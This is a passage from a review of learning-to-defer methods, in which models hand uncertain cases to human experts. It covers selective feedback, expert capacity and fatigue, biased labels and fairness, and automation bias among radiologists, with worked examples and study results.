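The rule depends on knowing the model's accuracy at each level of confidence, which the system has to learn during use. Only deferred cases get a true label, so when the system gives the model's answer, it has no label to check that answer against. This is called selective feedback, and it can make a mistake permanent. If the system overestimates the model's accuracy on some kind of case, it stops deferring those cases and no longer receives the labels that would correct the estimate.

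Suppose the model answers 60% of the questions at one confidence level correctly, and the first five answers that experts review are all correct. The chance of this is about 8%. A system that uses the average so far would estimate the model's accuracy at 100%. No threshold in the worked example is above 97%, so the system would never again defer a question at that confidence level, and 40% of its answers to those questions would be wrong.

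*To Defer or Not to Defer?* avoids this with a pessimistic estimate. In place of the average, the system uses the lowest accuracy that is still plausible given the reviews so far. If all *n* reviewed answers were right, the estimate is

$$\underline{h}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\log T+\log\log T}{n}\right),$$

where *T* is the planned number of rounds. For 100,000 rounds, five correct answers out of five give an estimate of only 6%, so the system keeps deferring. To get above a threshold of 77%, it would need 54 correct answers in a row. A model that is right 60% of the time has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of that. With no reviews at all, the estimate is zero.

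The researchers tested the method on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, using the small open model Qwen3-4B. The model answered each question 20 times, and its confidence was the share of answers that agreed. This confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, because even when all 20 answers agreed, they were right only 79% of the time. The penalty was 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 for a round of waiting, and the experts finished a case in 35% of rounds. The table gives the extra penalty over 100,000 rounds, compared with the best policy for someone who already knew the model's accuracy at each confidence level.

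| Policy | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| Pessimistic, with a less cautious bound | 40 |
| Pessimistic | 100 |
| Uses the average accuracy so far | 2,237 |
| Takes the model's confidence at face value | 2,579 |
| Learns the accuracies but ignores the queue, with the less cautious bound | 5,248 |
| Learns the accuracies but ignores the queue | 7,611 |

Ignoring the queue increased the total cost more than any other mistake here, but it made no difference when the experts could finish every deferred case before the next round. Taking the model's confidence at face value worked well when that confidence was nearly calibrated. On a set of mathematics problems with another small model, this approach had a total cost of 102, compared with 115 for the better pessimistic policy.

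Learning from averages led to high extra costs that also varied widely. In 100 runs of one test, the extra cost ranged from 11 to 10,658, depending largely on early luck, and it tended to be highest in the runs that deferred least.

Pessimism also makes the system defer some cases that it should keep, most noticeably when the model is good. Halfway through a test on school mathematics problems, the system had 2,649 labels for Qwen3-4B and 9,901 for a weaker model whose answers it deferred more often. With fewer labels, its estimates for the better model were more cautious than necessary. A label also arrives only after the case has reached the front of the queue, so a backlog slows down learning as well as reviews.

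Deferring a case to experts doesn't help if they never reach it. Lykouris and Weng describe a platform on which half of the text posts and 95% of the videos are harmful. The platform knows how often text posts are harmful but knows nothing about videos, which first appear when many text posts are already waiting. It uses high estimates of the loss from unreviewed posts, which favour review just as low estimates of the model's accuracy do. But moderators always take the next post from the longest queue, which here is always the text queue. With high probability, they never review any videos, and the platform keeps every video up.

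Lykouris and Weng's remedy is a separate queue for posts whose labels would help with later decisions. A post enters this queue if the platform is too unsure whether to keep or remove posts of its type, and moderators review it before any other. The queue holds only one post at a time, so collecting labels does not use up the moderators' capacity.

### More cases than the experts can review

A threshold that suits one hospital can overwhelm the experts at another. In the liver-imaging study by Kutlu and colleagues, for example, one network deferred about twice as many cases as planned. If experts keep receiving more cases than they can handle, some cases will go unreviewed however the queue is ordered, and the system has to choose which ones.

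Suppose 100 scans arrive in a morning, and a radiologist has time to read 20. The radiologist's chance of being right exceeds the model's by 0.30 on 20 of the scans, 0.10 on another 30 and 0.02 on the remaining 50. With a review cost of 0.05, the comparison rule defers 50 scans. If the radiologist reads 20 of these in random order and the model decides the rest, the reviews prevent 3.6 errors on average. If the system raises the review cost to 0.20, it defers only the 20 scans with the 0.30 difference, and the radiologist prevents 6 errors on average by reading them.

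Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove that this way of rationing reviews is the best one. In their setting, each person or model has to handle a set share of the cases. The best policy gives every decision-maker *a* a price $\lambda_a$ and assigns each case to whoever has the highest value of

$$\mu_a(x)-\lambda_a,$$

where $\mu_a(x)$ is the probability that *a* is right on case *x*. The price is higher for those whose time is scarcer.

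The right penalty for sending a case to each decision-maker depends on the cases that will arrive, so Wu and colleagues adjust it with a running count for each one. If a radiologist should read 20% of cases, the count rises by 0.8 whenever the radiologist gets a case and falls by 0.2 whenever someone else does, but it never drops below zero. The penalty is the count multiplied by a constant. A larger constant keeps workloads closer to their targets, but it weakens the guarantee on accuracy. The method controls a long-run average, so the radiologist can still receive too many cases in a busy hour.

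*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a method that strictly limits how many cases each expert can take from a batch, such as one day's work. One model estimates the right answer for each case. Another estimates how likely each expert is to be right, and needs only one expert's decision per training case. An optimisation program then assigns the whole batch at once to get the highest total chance of correct decisions within the limits.

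When experts have different strengths, assigning a batch of cases as a whole can produce more correct decisions than assigning them one at a time. Suppose one analyst is 95% reliable on each of two cases but has time for only one. A colleague is 90% reliable on the first and 60% on the second. If the system assigns the cases in order, the better analyst gets the first and the colleague gets the second, for 1.55 expected correct decisions. Swapping them gives 1.85.

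Alves and colleagues, who mostly work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, tested DeCCaF on artificial bank account applications modelled on real ones. A first model flagged suspicious applications, and DeCCaF then divided these alerts among nine simulated analysts and a classifier. The six scenarios differed in alert rate and in the penalty for false alarms, and each had 25 variations.

Misclassification costs were 8.4% lower on average. DeCCaF was significantly better in five scenarios, and the comparison was inconclusive in the sixth. In the scenario with the standard costs and the lower alert rate, where a missed fraud costs 1, the average cost per 100 alerts was:

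| Method | Cost |
|---|---|
| Classifier decides every alert | 4.58 |
| Random assignment | 4.00 |
| One-versus-all, passing cases on when an analyst is full | 3.63 |
| DeCCaF | 3.40 |

In the test, the classifier had to take about a tenth of the alerts, the same share as each analyst, whereas a real classifier can take almost any number. The results are therefore better evidence on how to divide work within a team than on how much a system should defer when the team is overloaded. In the two scenarios with the lowest penalty for false alarms, one of which was the inconclusive scenario, the second model also failed to predict which of an analyst's decisions would be right.

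Alves and colleagues argue against joint training when staffing varies. If the analysts are absent or fully occupied, a jointly trained classifier has to decide the cases it handles worst. A classifier trained on all cases is a safer fallback.

Assigning cases by skill can also distort performance reviews. An excellent analyst may get the hardest cases and end up with a worse record than a mediocre colleague. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving everyone random cases, which would allow a fair comparison and provide new training data.

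For AI agents, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that organisations set a maximum review load per person and, when it is exceeded, slow their agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

### Tired experts

Limits on the number of cases still treat an expert's hundredth decision of the day as being as good as the first. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, drop this assumption. In their system, FALCON, an expert's accuracy depends on ρ, the number of cases reviewed so far in a session of *L* cases:

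$$w(\rho)=\begin{cases} w_0+(w_{\text{peak}}-w_0)\left(\dfrac{\rho}{\hat\rho L}\right)^2 & \text{while warming up, } \rho\le\hat\rho L,\\[2ex] w_{\text{base}}+\dfrac{w_{\text{peak}}-w_{\text{base}}}{1+\exp[k(\rho-\bar\rho L)]} & \text{afterwards.}\end{cases}$$

Accuracy starts at $w_0$, rises to $w_{\text{peak}}$ and then falls towards $w_{\text{base}}$ along an S-shaped curve. The fall is half complete after $\barρL$ cases, and *k* sets how steep it is. In one of Zhang and colleagues' example curves, applied to a session of 200 cases, accuracy starts at 90%, reaches 100% after ten reviews, and falls to 85% after 75 and about 72% after 100.

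FALCON's policy receives both the image and the current value of ρ, which goes up by one only when the expert decides a case, so each deferral changes the conditions for later ones. Zhang and colleagues train the policy by reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct final decision and penalizing too many or too few deferrals. For coverage of about 40%, for example, they keep the share of deferred cases between 55% and 65%.

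In this simulation, fatigue depends only on the number of reviews, and the expert finds every image equally hard. The expert's expected number of correct decisions therefore depends on how many cases the system defers, not on which ones or when. Deferring one more case, even an early one, raises that number only by as much as an extra review at the end of the session, when the expert is least accurate. On the example curve, once the expert is due to review 100 cases, deferring another helps only if the model's chance of being right on it is below about 72%.

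Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four other deferral methods by the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage, where higher is better. FALCON did best on all four image datasets, by between 0.9 and 3.0 points out of 100. On CIFAR-100, they also tried three patterns of fatigue without retraining the systems for each pattern:

| Expert's accuracy during the session | FALCON | Best other method |
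|---|---|---|
| Stays high | 79.7 | 77.3 |
| Declines gradually | 76.2 | 71.6 |
| Drops quickly | 71.7 | 67.5 |

FALCON's advantage was larger when the expert got tired. This may be because FALCON is better at recognising the model's likely errors, or because it spreads reviews more evenly across sessions. At a given coverage, the advantage can't come from deferring cases while the expert is fresh, because timing makes no difference in the simulation. When the expert's accuracy stayed high, no method gained anything from sharing the cases between the model and the expert.

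All the experts were simulated. For one test, Zhang and colleagues took the fatigue curve from a 1997 study of mammogram reading, in which radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. They applied it to simulated decisions about colon tissue, and FALCON again did best. FALCON counts every review equally, though Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that harder cases may be more tiring. They also leave out any recovery during a session.

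### Evidence from radiologists at work

Experiments suggest that a day of reading modestly impairs accuracy. *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology* describes a study in which 40 radiologists and residents looked for fractures in 60 bone exams, once before any clinical work and once after a day of it. Accuracy was at least 4% lower after the day's work, and the readers had more trouble keeping their eyes in focus. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* adds that fracture detection fell more among residents than among senior radiologists. It also mentions older studies, some of which found that radiologists detected fewer lung nodules late in the day, while others found no change.

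Hospital records also link errors to long shifts. According to *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging*, radiologists' errors occur on average nine hours into a shift and are most common between the tenth and twelfth hours. If errors were spread evenly over a 12-hour shift, the average would be six hours. For CT angiography and MRI, the same review reports 15 major discrepancies (serious disagreements with a later reading) per 10,000 exams on day shifts, 20 in the evening and 23 overnight. For X-rays, ultrasound and ordinary CT, the rate rose only from 13 by day to 14 overnight.

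*Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy* (Hanna, Lamoureux and colleagues, 2018) studied 2.9 million exams from a company that reads scans remotely. It relied on a second radiologist or an internal quality check to find discrepancies, so it left out any errors that nobody noticed. Night shifts may also bring different patients and different radiologists, so fatigue may not explain the whole difference in errors between night and day shifts.

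Workload and rest may matter more than the time of day. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* found that emergency reports written at night in one hospital department were corrected no more often than those written by day. Radiologists there handled about 20 reports an hour at night and 26 by day. They worked at most 12 hours in a row and had 24 hours of rest before a night shift and 48 hours after it. The study didn't vary workload and rest separately, so it cannot show which helped. Many departments have less room to limit workload and provide rest. *Workload for radiologists during on-call hours* found that the on-call workload increased fourfold between 2006 and 2020.

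Taylor-Phillips and Stinton (2019), in *Fatigue in radiology*, call for trials of measures against fatigue, and deferral could be one of them. Deferral leaves experts with fewer cases, but those cases may be more demanding on average. In the German PRAIM study, the exams that the AI had tagged as normal were the quickest to read. A hundred deferred exams could therefore be more tiring than a hundred ordinary ones, and a limit on the number of exams based on ordinary work would then be too high. Users of AI agents may have the opposite problem, because they can tire of approving a long series of trivial requests.

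## What goes wrong when the experts are biased or the labels are wrong?

An expert who is rested and has time for every case can still be wrong more often about some groups of people than about others. A deferral policy can limit the harm by sending that expert fewer cases from the groups they misjudge more often, but only if its training data show where the expert goes wrong.

### Offsetting a biased decision-maker

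Madras and colleagues tested the idea on two datasets. COMPAS contains records of American criminal defendants, and the task was to predict who would reoffend. The two groups were black and non-black defendants. Heritage Health contains insurance records, and the task was to predict which patients had a raised score for serious illness. The two groups were patients over and under 70.

The decision-makers were neural networks with information that the model lacked. For COMPAS, the network was given data on which defendants had gone on to reoffend violently, which no real judge would have. It was wrong on 24% of defendants, compared with 29% for the model. Madras and colleagues used this network as an accurate decision-maker and made two worse ones. They trained a biased one to treat the two groups differently, and made an inconsistent one by reversing 30% of the decisions on younger defendants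 or male patients.

Their measure of fairness was equalized odds, which requires both groups to have the same false-positive rate (FPR) and the same false-negative rate (FNR). The gap between groups 0 and 1 is

$$\tfrac12\Big(|\text{FPR}_0-\text{FPR}_1|+|\text{FNR}_0-\text{FNR}_1|\Big).$$

Training added this gap to the loss, multiplied by a weight that set how much accuracy to give up for fairness.

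Learning to defer gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than a reject option that did not account for who would take the case, both with the accurate decision-maker and with the biased one. With the biased decision-maker, the policy deferred at different rates for the two groups and deferred less overall, often fewer than 20% of cases. The inconsistent decision-maker was less accurate than the model, but the best combined systems outperformed both. These systems deferred more of the cases on which the decision-maker was reliable, and accuracy also improved in the subgroup where it had been lowest.

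To offset the inconsistency, the policy had to use details such as a defendant's age as well as the model's score.

### When the expert's opinion is the label

Madras and colleagues had a recorded outcome for every case, so training could count the decision-maker's errors. Many datasets have only an expert's opinion. Suppose a clinic sees equal numbers of patients from groups A and B, and a doctor is much less accurate on group B. The table shows what we would infer from the training data with two kinds of label, assuming each case has two possible answers and the model's errors are independent of the doctor's.

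| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Biopsy as the label** | | |
| Model right | 85% | 80% |
| Doctor right | 95% | 70% |
| Apparent gain from deferring | +10 points | −10 points |
| **Doctor's opinion as the label** | | |
| Model "right" | 81.5% | 62% |
| Doctor "right" | 100% | 100% |
| Apparent gain from deferring | +18.5 points | +38 points |

When biopsy results are the labels, the policy defers group A to the doctor and leaves group B to the model, and the system is right on 87.5% of patients. If the doctor's opinion is used as the label instead, the doctor appears to be perfect, so the policy defers every patient. Accuracy then falls to 82.5%, the same as for the model alone.

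Deferring looks most valuable in group B, because cases where the model is right and the doctor is wrong are counted as model errors. If the doctor has time for only half of the patients, the policy sends the doctor group B, and accuracy falls to 77.5%. A model trained on the doctor's opinions would also learn any consistent bias in them. It would then disagree with the doctor less often, making the bias even harder to notice.

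Labels from biopsies can have a similar flaw if the expert decides who gets a biopsy. Women whose mammograms look normal to radiologists usually don't have one. A test set that includes only cancers found by double reading, like that of Leibig and colleagues, would therefore hide any tendency of both readers to miss cancers in a particular group.

Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines*, study systems in which the people who take the deferred cases also supply the training labels. For example, a company's staff might label the first job applications and later decide the ones its classifier defers. In their model, each expert is biased against one of two groups, and is right half the time on that group and always right on the other. If 75% of the experts are biased against the same group and the system picks one at random, accuracy is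 62.5% for that group and 87.5% for the other.

Keswani and colleagues prove that training does not shrink this gap, because it rewards experts for agreeing with the system's own answers, which already contain the majority's bias. They propose starting with outside information about which expert suits which cases, such as the dialect a moderator writes in, or each expert's answers on a few posts the designer labelled by hand.

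One experiment tested this on artificial data with two simulated experts, each reliable on a different kind of case. Giving the better-suited expert an initial weight of 0.6 and the other 0.4 led to 92% accuracy in one run, compared with about 60% with equal weights. The system can also find good experts that the outside information missed, but the proof assumes that accurate experts start with more than half of the total weight.

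### Several experts with different biases

When independent labels are available, a system can try to learn which expert to trust on which group. Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021), in *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, trained a policy that weights each expert and the classifier for each case, then combines their answers. They also tried two fairer versions. The balanced version counts every group equally in the loss, whatever its size. The minimax version minimises the highest loss of any group.

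The task was to recognise offensive tweets, and the two groups were tweets in African-American English and all others. In the first test, 15 of 20 simulated experts were less accurate on African-American English, and the other five were less accurate on the rest. The ordinary policy was right on 92% of tweets, with a gap of 8 percentage points between the two groups. The minimax version was right on 98%, with a gap of 1 point.

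The second test used labels that 170 crowdworkers had given to 1,471 tweets, about ten per tweet. The fairer versions made no real difference:

| | Accuracy | Gap between dialects |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 78% | 4 points |
| Ordinary policy | 85% | 4 points |
| Balanced | 84% | 6 points |
| Minimax | 85% | 4 points |

Keswani and colleagues point out that each worker had labelled few tweets, which made it hard to learn who was good at what. The workers' biases also partly cancelled out. 75 of the 170 workers were more accurate on tweets in African-American English and 92 were more accurate on the other tweets, so there may have been little shared bias to correct. A simple majority vote of the workers was right on about 87% of tweets, slightly more than any of the trained systems.

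The "correct" labels in both tests were majority votes by earlier annotators, so this experiment could not have detected any bias those annotators shared with the crowdworkers.

### How confidence thresholds widen gaps

A policy can also treat groups unequally because of the model's own errors. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) examined how withholding a model's least confident answers affects different groups. One of their five datasets contained chest X-rays, in which the model had to detect fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to rely on the tube as a sign of fluid. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, who may be the ones not yet diagnosed or treated.

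Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models withheld more answers, but the results were much worse for the group with the lowest accuracy. Its accuracy fell steadily on celebrity photographs and rose and fell on three other datasets, including the X-rays and a set of online comments. On the fifth dataset, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, its accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when the model kept the most confident half of its answers, while the second-worst group's accuracy rose from 77% to 95%.

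Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which equals the model's confidence when it is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. A threshold τ removes every case with a margin between −τ and τ. Accuracy on the remaining cases is

$$\frac{P(\text{margin}\ge\tau)}{P(\text{margin}\ge\tau)+P(\text{margin}\le-\tau)}.$$

Suppose the margins in a group follow a bell curve. If its centre is above zero, the model is right more often than wrong, and its more confident answers are right more often than its less confident ones, so raising the threshold improves accuracy. If the centre is below zero, confident answers are wrong even more often than less confident ones, and raising the threshold lowers accuracy. Jones and colleagues prove this for a broad family of symmetric curves, with 50% accuracy as the dividing line.

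In this invented example, both groups have bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred at 1 for the majority and −0.25 for the minority. The threshold is 1.

| | Share of cases | Accuracy on all cases | Share deferred | Accuracy on kept cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 90% | 84% | 48% | 96% |
| Minority | 10% | 40% | 67% | 32% |
| Everyone | 100% | 80% | 50% | 91% |

The last row is misleading on its own because it makes the threshold appear to work well. A minority group that starts above 50% accuracy gains from the threshold but can still fall further behind. If its curve were centred at 0.25, its accuracy would rise from 60% to 68%, and the gap would grow from 24 to 27 points.

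Jones and colleagues measured accuracy only on the cases that the models kept. Each group's overall accuracy also depends on the experts. In the example, if the experts are right on 95% of the deferred cases in both groups, overall accuracy is 95% for the majority and 74% for the minority, and the gap shrinks from 44 points to 21. If they are still right on 95% of the majority's deferred cases but only half of the minority's, the gap grows to 51 points. Confidence thresholds send most of the minority's cases to experts, so any bias the experts have against that group has a larger effect on its overall accuracy.

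To fix this, Jones and colleagues trained each model on the loss of its worst group, as in the minimax version above. These models had similar accuracy across groups, and withholding uncertain answers then helped the worst group too, although small gaps remained on two datasets. The method requires knowing which group each training case belongs to. The experiments involved no experts, real or simulated.

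### Fairness constraints without group labels

In their fairness experiments, Madras and colleagues assumed that the system has each person's group label, and one version of their method used separate thresholds for each group. A hospital may not have these labels or may not be allowed to use them. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation* (Zhang, Masroor and colleagues, 2026) presents PecMan, a method that needs group labels only during training. PecMan has a separate classifier for each group. For each image, one network selects which classifiers to use and whether to ask a clinician, and another combines the answers from the classifiers and any clinician consulted.

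Zhang and colleagues tested PecMan on skin lesions, mammograms and two sets of chest X-rays, with groups defined by sex, age or race. Their score rises with accuracy, falls with differences between groups, and is averaged over levels of coverage. On a 100-point scale, PecMan scored 1.1 to 3.6 points higher than a version of Madras and colleagues' fair deferral method.

Much of this advantage may come from combining the clinician's answer with the model's. LECODU, an earlier method that also does this but has no fairness term, scored at least as well as fair deferral on all four datasets. The clinicians were simulated, with random errors that did not depend on how hard the image was. Only the simulated mammogram reader was less accurate on one group than the other (92% for women up to 55 and 98% for older women), and PecMan's lead over fair deferral was smallest on that dataset. The experiment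 is weak evidence that PecMan can correct for a biased clinician.

### Unequal rates of deferral

Even if experts are equally accurate for everyone, deferral can burden one group more. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) considers a lender whose software withholds uncertain predictions from its loan officers. Applicants from groups with sparse credit records would go through unaided manual review more often. They would wait longer, and their outcomes would depend more on which officer they got. Soen and colleagues mention that the pattern of deferrals in a loan system could also reveal applicants' demographic details.

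Sargeant and colleagues argue that such a threshold could be indirect discrimination under the United Kingdom's Equality Act 2010. Under the Act, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The lender would have to explain why less discriminatory options would not work, such as recalibrating the model, using different thresholds for different groups, or showing officers the prediction with a warning. However, officers might misread the warning and overrule favourable predictions for the groups it should protect. The analysis relies on hypothetical lending and sentencing cases, not measured delays or decisions.

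Small groups are especially at risk because a model has little evidence about them and is less confident in its predictions for them. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) therefore proposes that the model use data from the broader groups they belong to before abstaining.

Unequal abstention rates are not always unfair. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) audited models that predict students' performance and abstain on about 20% of cases. Abstention rates were 19–22% for every gender category, but they were higher in school years 9–11 (22–29%) than in years 5–8 (15–18%). The paper attributes the increase to harder mathematics and does not treat it as unfair. This defence would be weaker if the model were uncertain because its designer had collected too little data on a group, which the designer could correct.

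Uneven deferral can also make the experts less accurate. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Much of the Same* that three deferral methods sent a disproportionate share of rare cases to experts. On chest X-rays, with a target of deferring 10% of images, the methods deferred 38% to 48% of those showing a collapsed lung. A hospital may want sick patients sent to a doctor, but in other tasks experts can end up with a long run of similar cases.

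To see how people cope with such runs, Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 lay participants to classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or non-smooth. Participants classified smooth galaxies correctly 72% of the time when half of the images were smooth, but only 62% when 90% were. Likewise, participants who saw mostly non-smooth galaxies did worse on the non-smooth ones. Overall accuracy averaged 75% with an even mix and about 65% with either uneven mix, but this difference was not statistically significant.

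One explanation is that people expect a mixture and begin to doubt a long run of identical answers. In the uneven sets, the longer participants had given the same answer, the more likely they were to be wrong when they switched. Participants received no feedback, and nobody told them what mix to expect. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning experts that most deferred cases may have the same answer, but did not test whether this helps.

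## Do people judge deferred cases as well as the training data assumed?

Designers train a deferral policy on decisions experts made when they still saw every case. Once the policy is running, experts know that the system has deferred the case in front of them. They also see a different and harder mix of cases, and they get less practice on the kinds the system handles. Each of these changes can lead an expert to judge the same case differently.

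Suppose radiologists in the records were right on 90% of a certain kind of X-ray, the model is right on 85%, and each review counts as 0.02 of an error. Deferring these X-rays saves the equivalent of 3 errors per 100. If the radiologists' accuracy on them falls to 84% after launch, deferring adds the equivalent of 3 errors per 100, and the old records don't show the change. A harder set of cases doesn't cause this problem by itself if the records contain enough hard X-rays, because the policy already accounts for the radiologists' lower accuracy on them.

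### Telling people about the deferral

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested how people's answers depend on what the system shows them. People had to decide whether a photograph from a motion-triggered camera in the Serengeti contained an animal. The system deferred the photographs whose model scores fell in a range where the model was often wrong, about 1% of the total. The model was right on 97.8% of the photographs it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred.

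Bondi and colleagues recruited 198 people online and gave each of them 80 deferred photographs, chosen so that the model was right on half. Each participant saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a note that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction and 20 with both. The average accuracy was:

| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral not mentioned | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
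| Deferral mentioned | 61.9% | about 59% |

The right-hand column is calculated from the averages in the paper. Mentioning the deferral helped, possibly because participants expected a difficult photograph and concentrated harder, but Bondi and colleagues did not measure how long people looked at the photographs.

Showing participants the model's prediction lowered their accuracy because people and the model tended to fail on the same photographs. With no message, participants were right on about half of the photographs the model got wrong, and seeing only its prediction lowered their accuracy on these by 8.7 percentage points. On the photographs the model got right, seeing the prediction raised accuracy by only 5.1 points, since most participants would have agreed with it anyway. At these rates, showing the prediction alone helps only if the model is right on more than 63% of the deferred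 photographs, and in the full test set it was right on fewer than that.

Two experts who work with the Serengeti photographs also did better when they knew a photograph had been deferred, but Bondi and colleagues do not expect the same pattern in every task. Their participants saw the deferral message on only half of the photographs. In a real queue every case is deferred, so experts may stop noticing the message.

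### Advice from an uncertain model

Automation bias can lead professionals, too, to follow a wrong suggestion. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, studied 27 radiologists who rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging findings. The radiologists believed that the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

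| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared readings of brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 63% of readings without AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers did not change their ratings, but each group had only 30 such readings. The setting was also artificial, so these figures do not predict how often a working radiologist would be misled by a real product.

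Wrong reassurance can do more harm than a false alarm. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when AI wrongly suggested there was no cancer. Eye tracking showed readers also spent less time looking at the cancers.

Radiologists can also give good advice too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with or without an AI's probabilities, and with or without the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use. The study measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five specialists. Clinical history improved the readings. The AI's predictions made no difference on average, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Readings improved when the AI was confident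 but got worse when it was uncertain. The predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure, while making confident radiologists less accurate.

Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own judgment, and they treated the two as independent evidence although both relied on the same X-ray. Underweighting alone would only lose part of the AI's benefit, but double counting can make a diagnosis worse. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease before the X-ray, and the same faint shadow leads both the radiologist and the AI to raise that to 70%. If neither has any other evidence, the right answer is still 70%. A radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as independent multiplies the odds, 7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9, and gets a probability of 84%.

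A policy based on confidence defers the cases on which the AI is uncertain, which are the ones where its predictions did harm. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best arrangement would give most cases to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own judgment, many more patients would benefit from a reading with AI assistance.

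The two sets of results seem to conflict, since Dratsch's radiologists relied on the AI too much and Agarwal's too little. The form of the advice may explain some of the difference. Dratsch's radiologists saw a single suggested rating, after a run of ten correct ones, while Agarwal's saw probabilities.

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks and found that years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict how AI assistance affected a radiologist. Wrong advice may hurt experienced radiologists less, but correct advice may also help them less. A hospital therefore can't assume that its senior staff will use the model's predictions well.

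### A different mix of cases

People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. One reason is that a reader who expects few cancers demands stronger evidence before recalling a woman. Suppose that each mammogram gives the reader an impression of suspicion, which follows a bell curve centred at 0 for healthy women and at 2 for women with cancer, both with a standard deviation of 1. If π is the share of women with cancer, the cut-off that gives the fewest errors is

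$$t = 1+\tfrac12\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

When half of the women have cancer, the cut-off is 1 and the reader misses 16% of cancers. When one in ten has cancer, the cut-off rises to 2.1, the reader misses 54% of cancers, and false alarms fall from 16% to 2%. The reader's ability to tell women with cancer from women without it is the same in both cases. Real radiologists treat a missed cancer as worse than a false alarm, which lowers the cut-off, but it still rises as cancer becomes rarer. Readers may also stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything.

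Triage changes the prevalence of cancer in the exams that radiologists read. In the Spanish AITIC trial, 0.8% of all exams contained a known cancer, compared with 2.1% of those left after the AI had cleared the rest. If radiologists adjust to the higher prevalence, they should miss fewer cancers and recall more healthy women. Recalls did rise in AITIC, but the AI's marks on the images could also explain that. By the same reasoning, radiologists who read only the cleared exams should miss a larger share of cancers, because only about 0.06% of those exams contained a known cancer.

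When the AI also decides the most suspicious exams, cancer can become less common among the exams left for radiologists. Suppose 10,000 exams include 60 cancers. The AI clears 6,000 exams with 3 cancers and recalls 200 women, 40 of whom have cancer. The radiologists then receive 3,800 exams with 17 cancers, a prevalence of about 0.45%, compared with 0.6% across all exams.

Expert records can come from yet another mix of cases. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) studied the effect of high prevalence in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* by giving radiologists equal numbers of exams with and without cancer. A policy trained on readings from such a set could overestimate the radiologists' sensitivity in ordinary screening.

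However, the direction of the effect may differ between tasks. In the galaxy experiment by Pesenti and colleagues, people did worse on the common kind of galaxy.

### Detection without AI after routine use

An expert who relies on AI for part of a task may become worse at doing that part unaided. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect at four Polish centres. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen, and from then on they switched it on or off according to the date.

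The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. It fell from 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The rate still fell after they adjusted for patients' age and sex.

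With the software on, the detection rate was 25.3%. AI seemed to raise detection by 2.9 percentage points compared with unaided colonoscopies in the same months. But the rate was 3.1 points lower than before AI arrived, although that difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomized trials may have overstated the benefit of such software if using it also lowered detection in the unaided comparison group.

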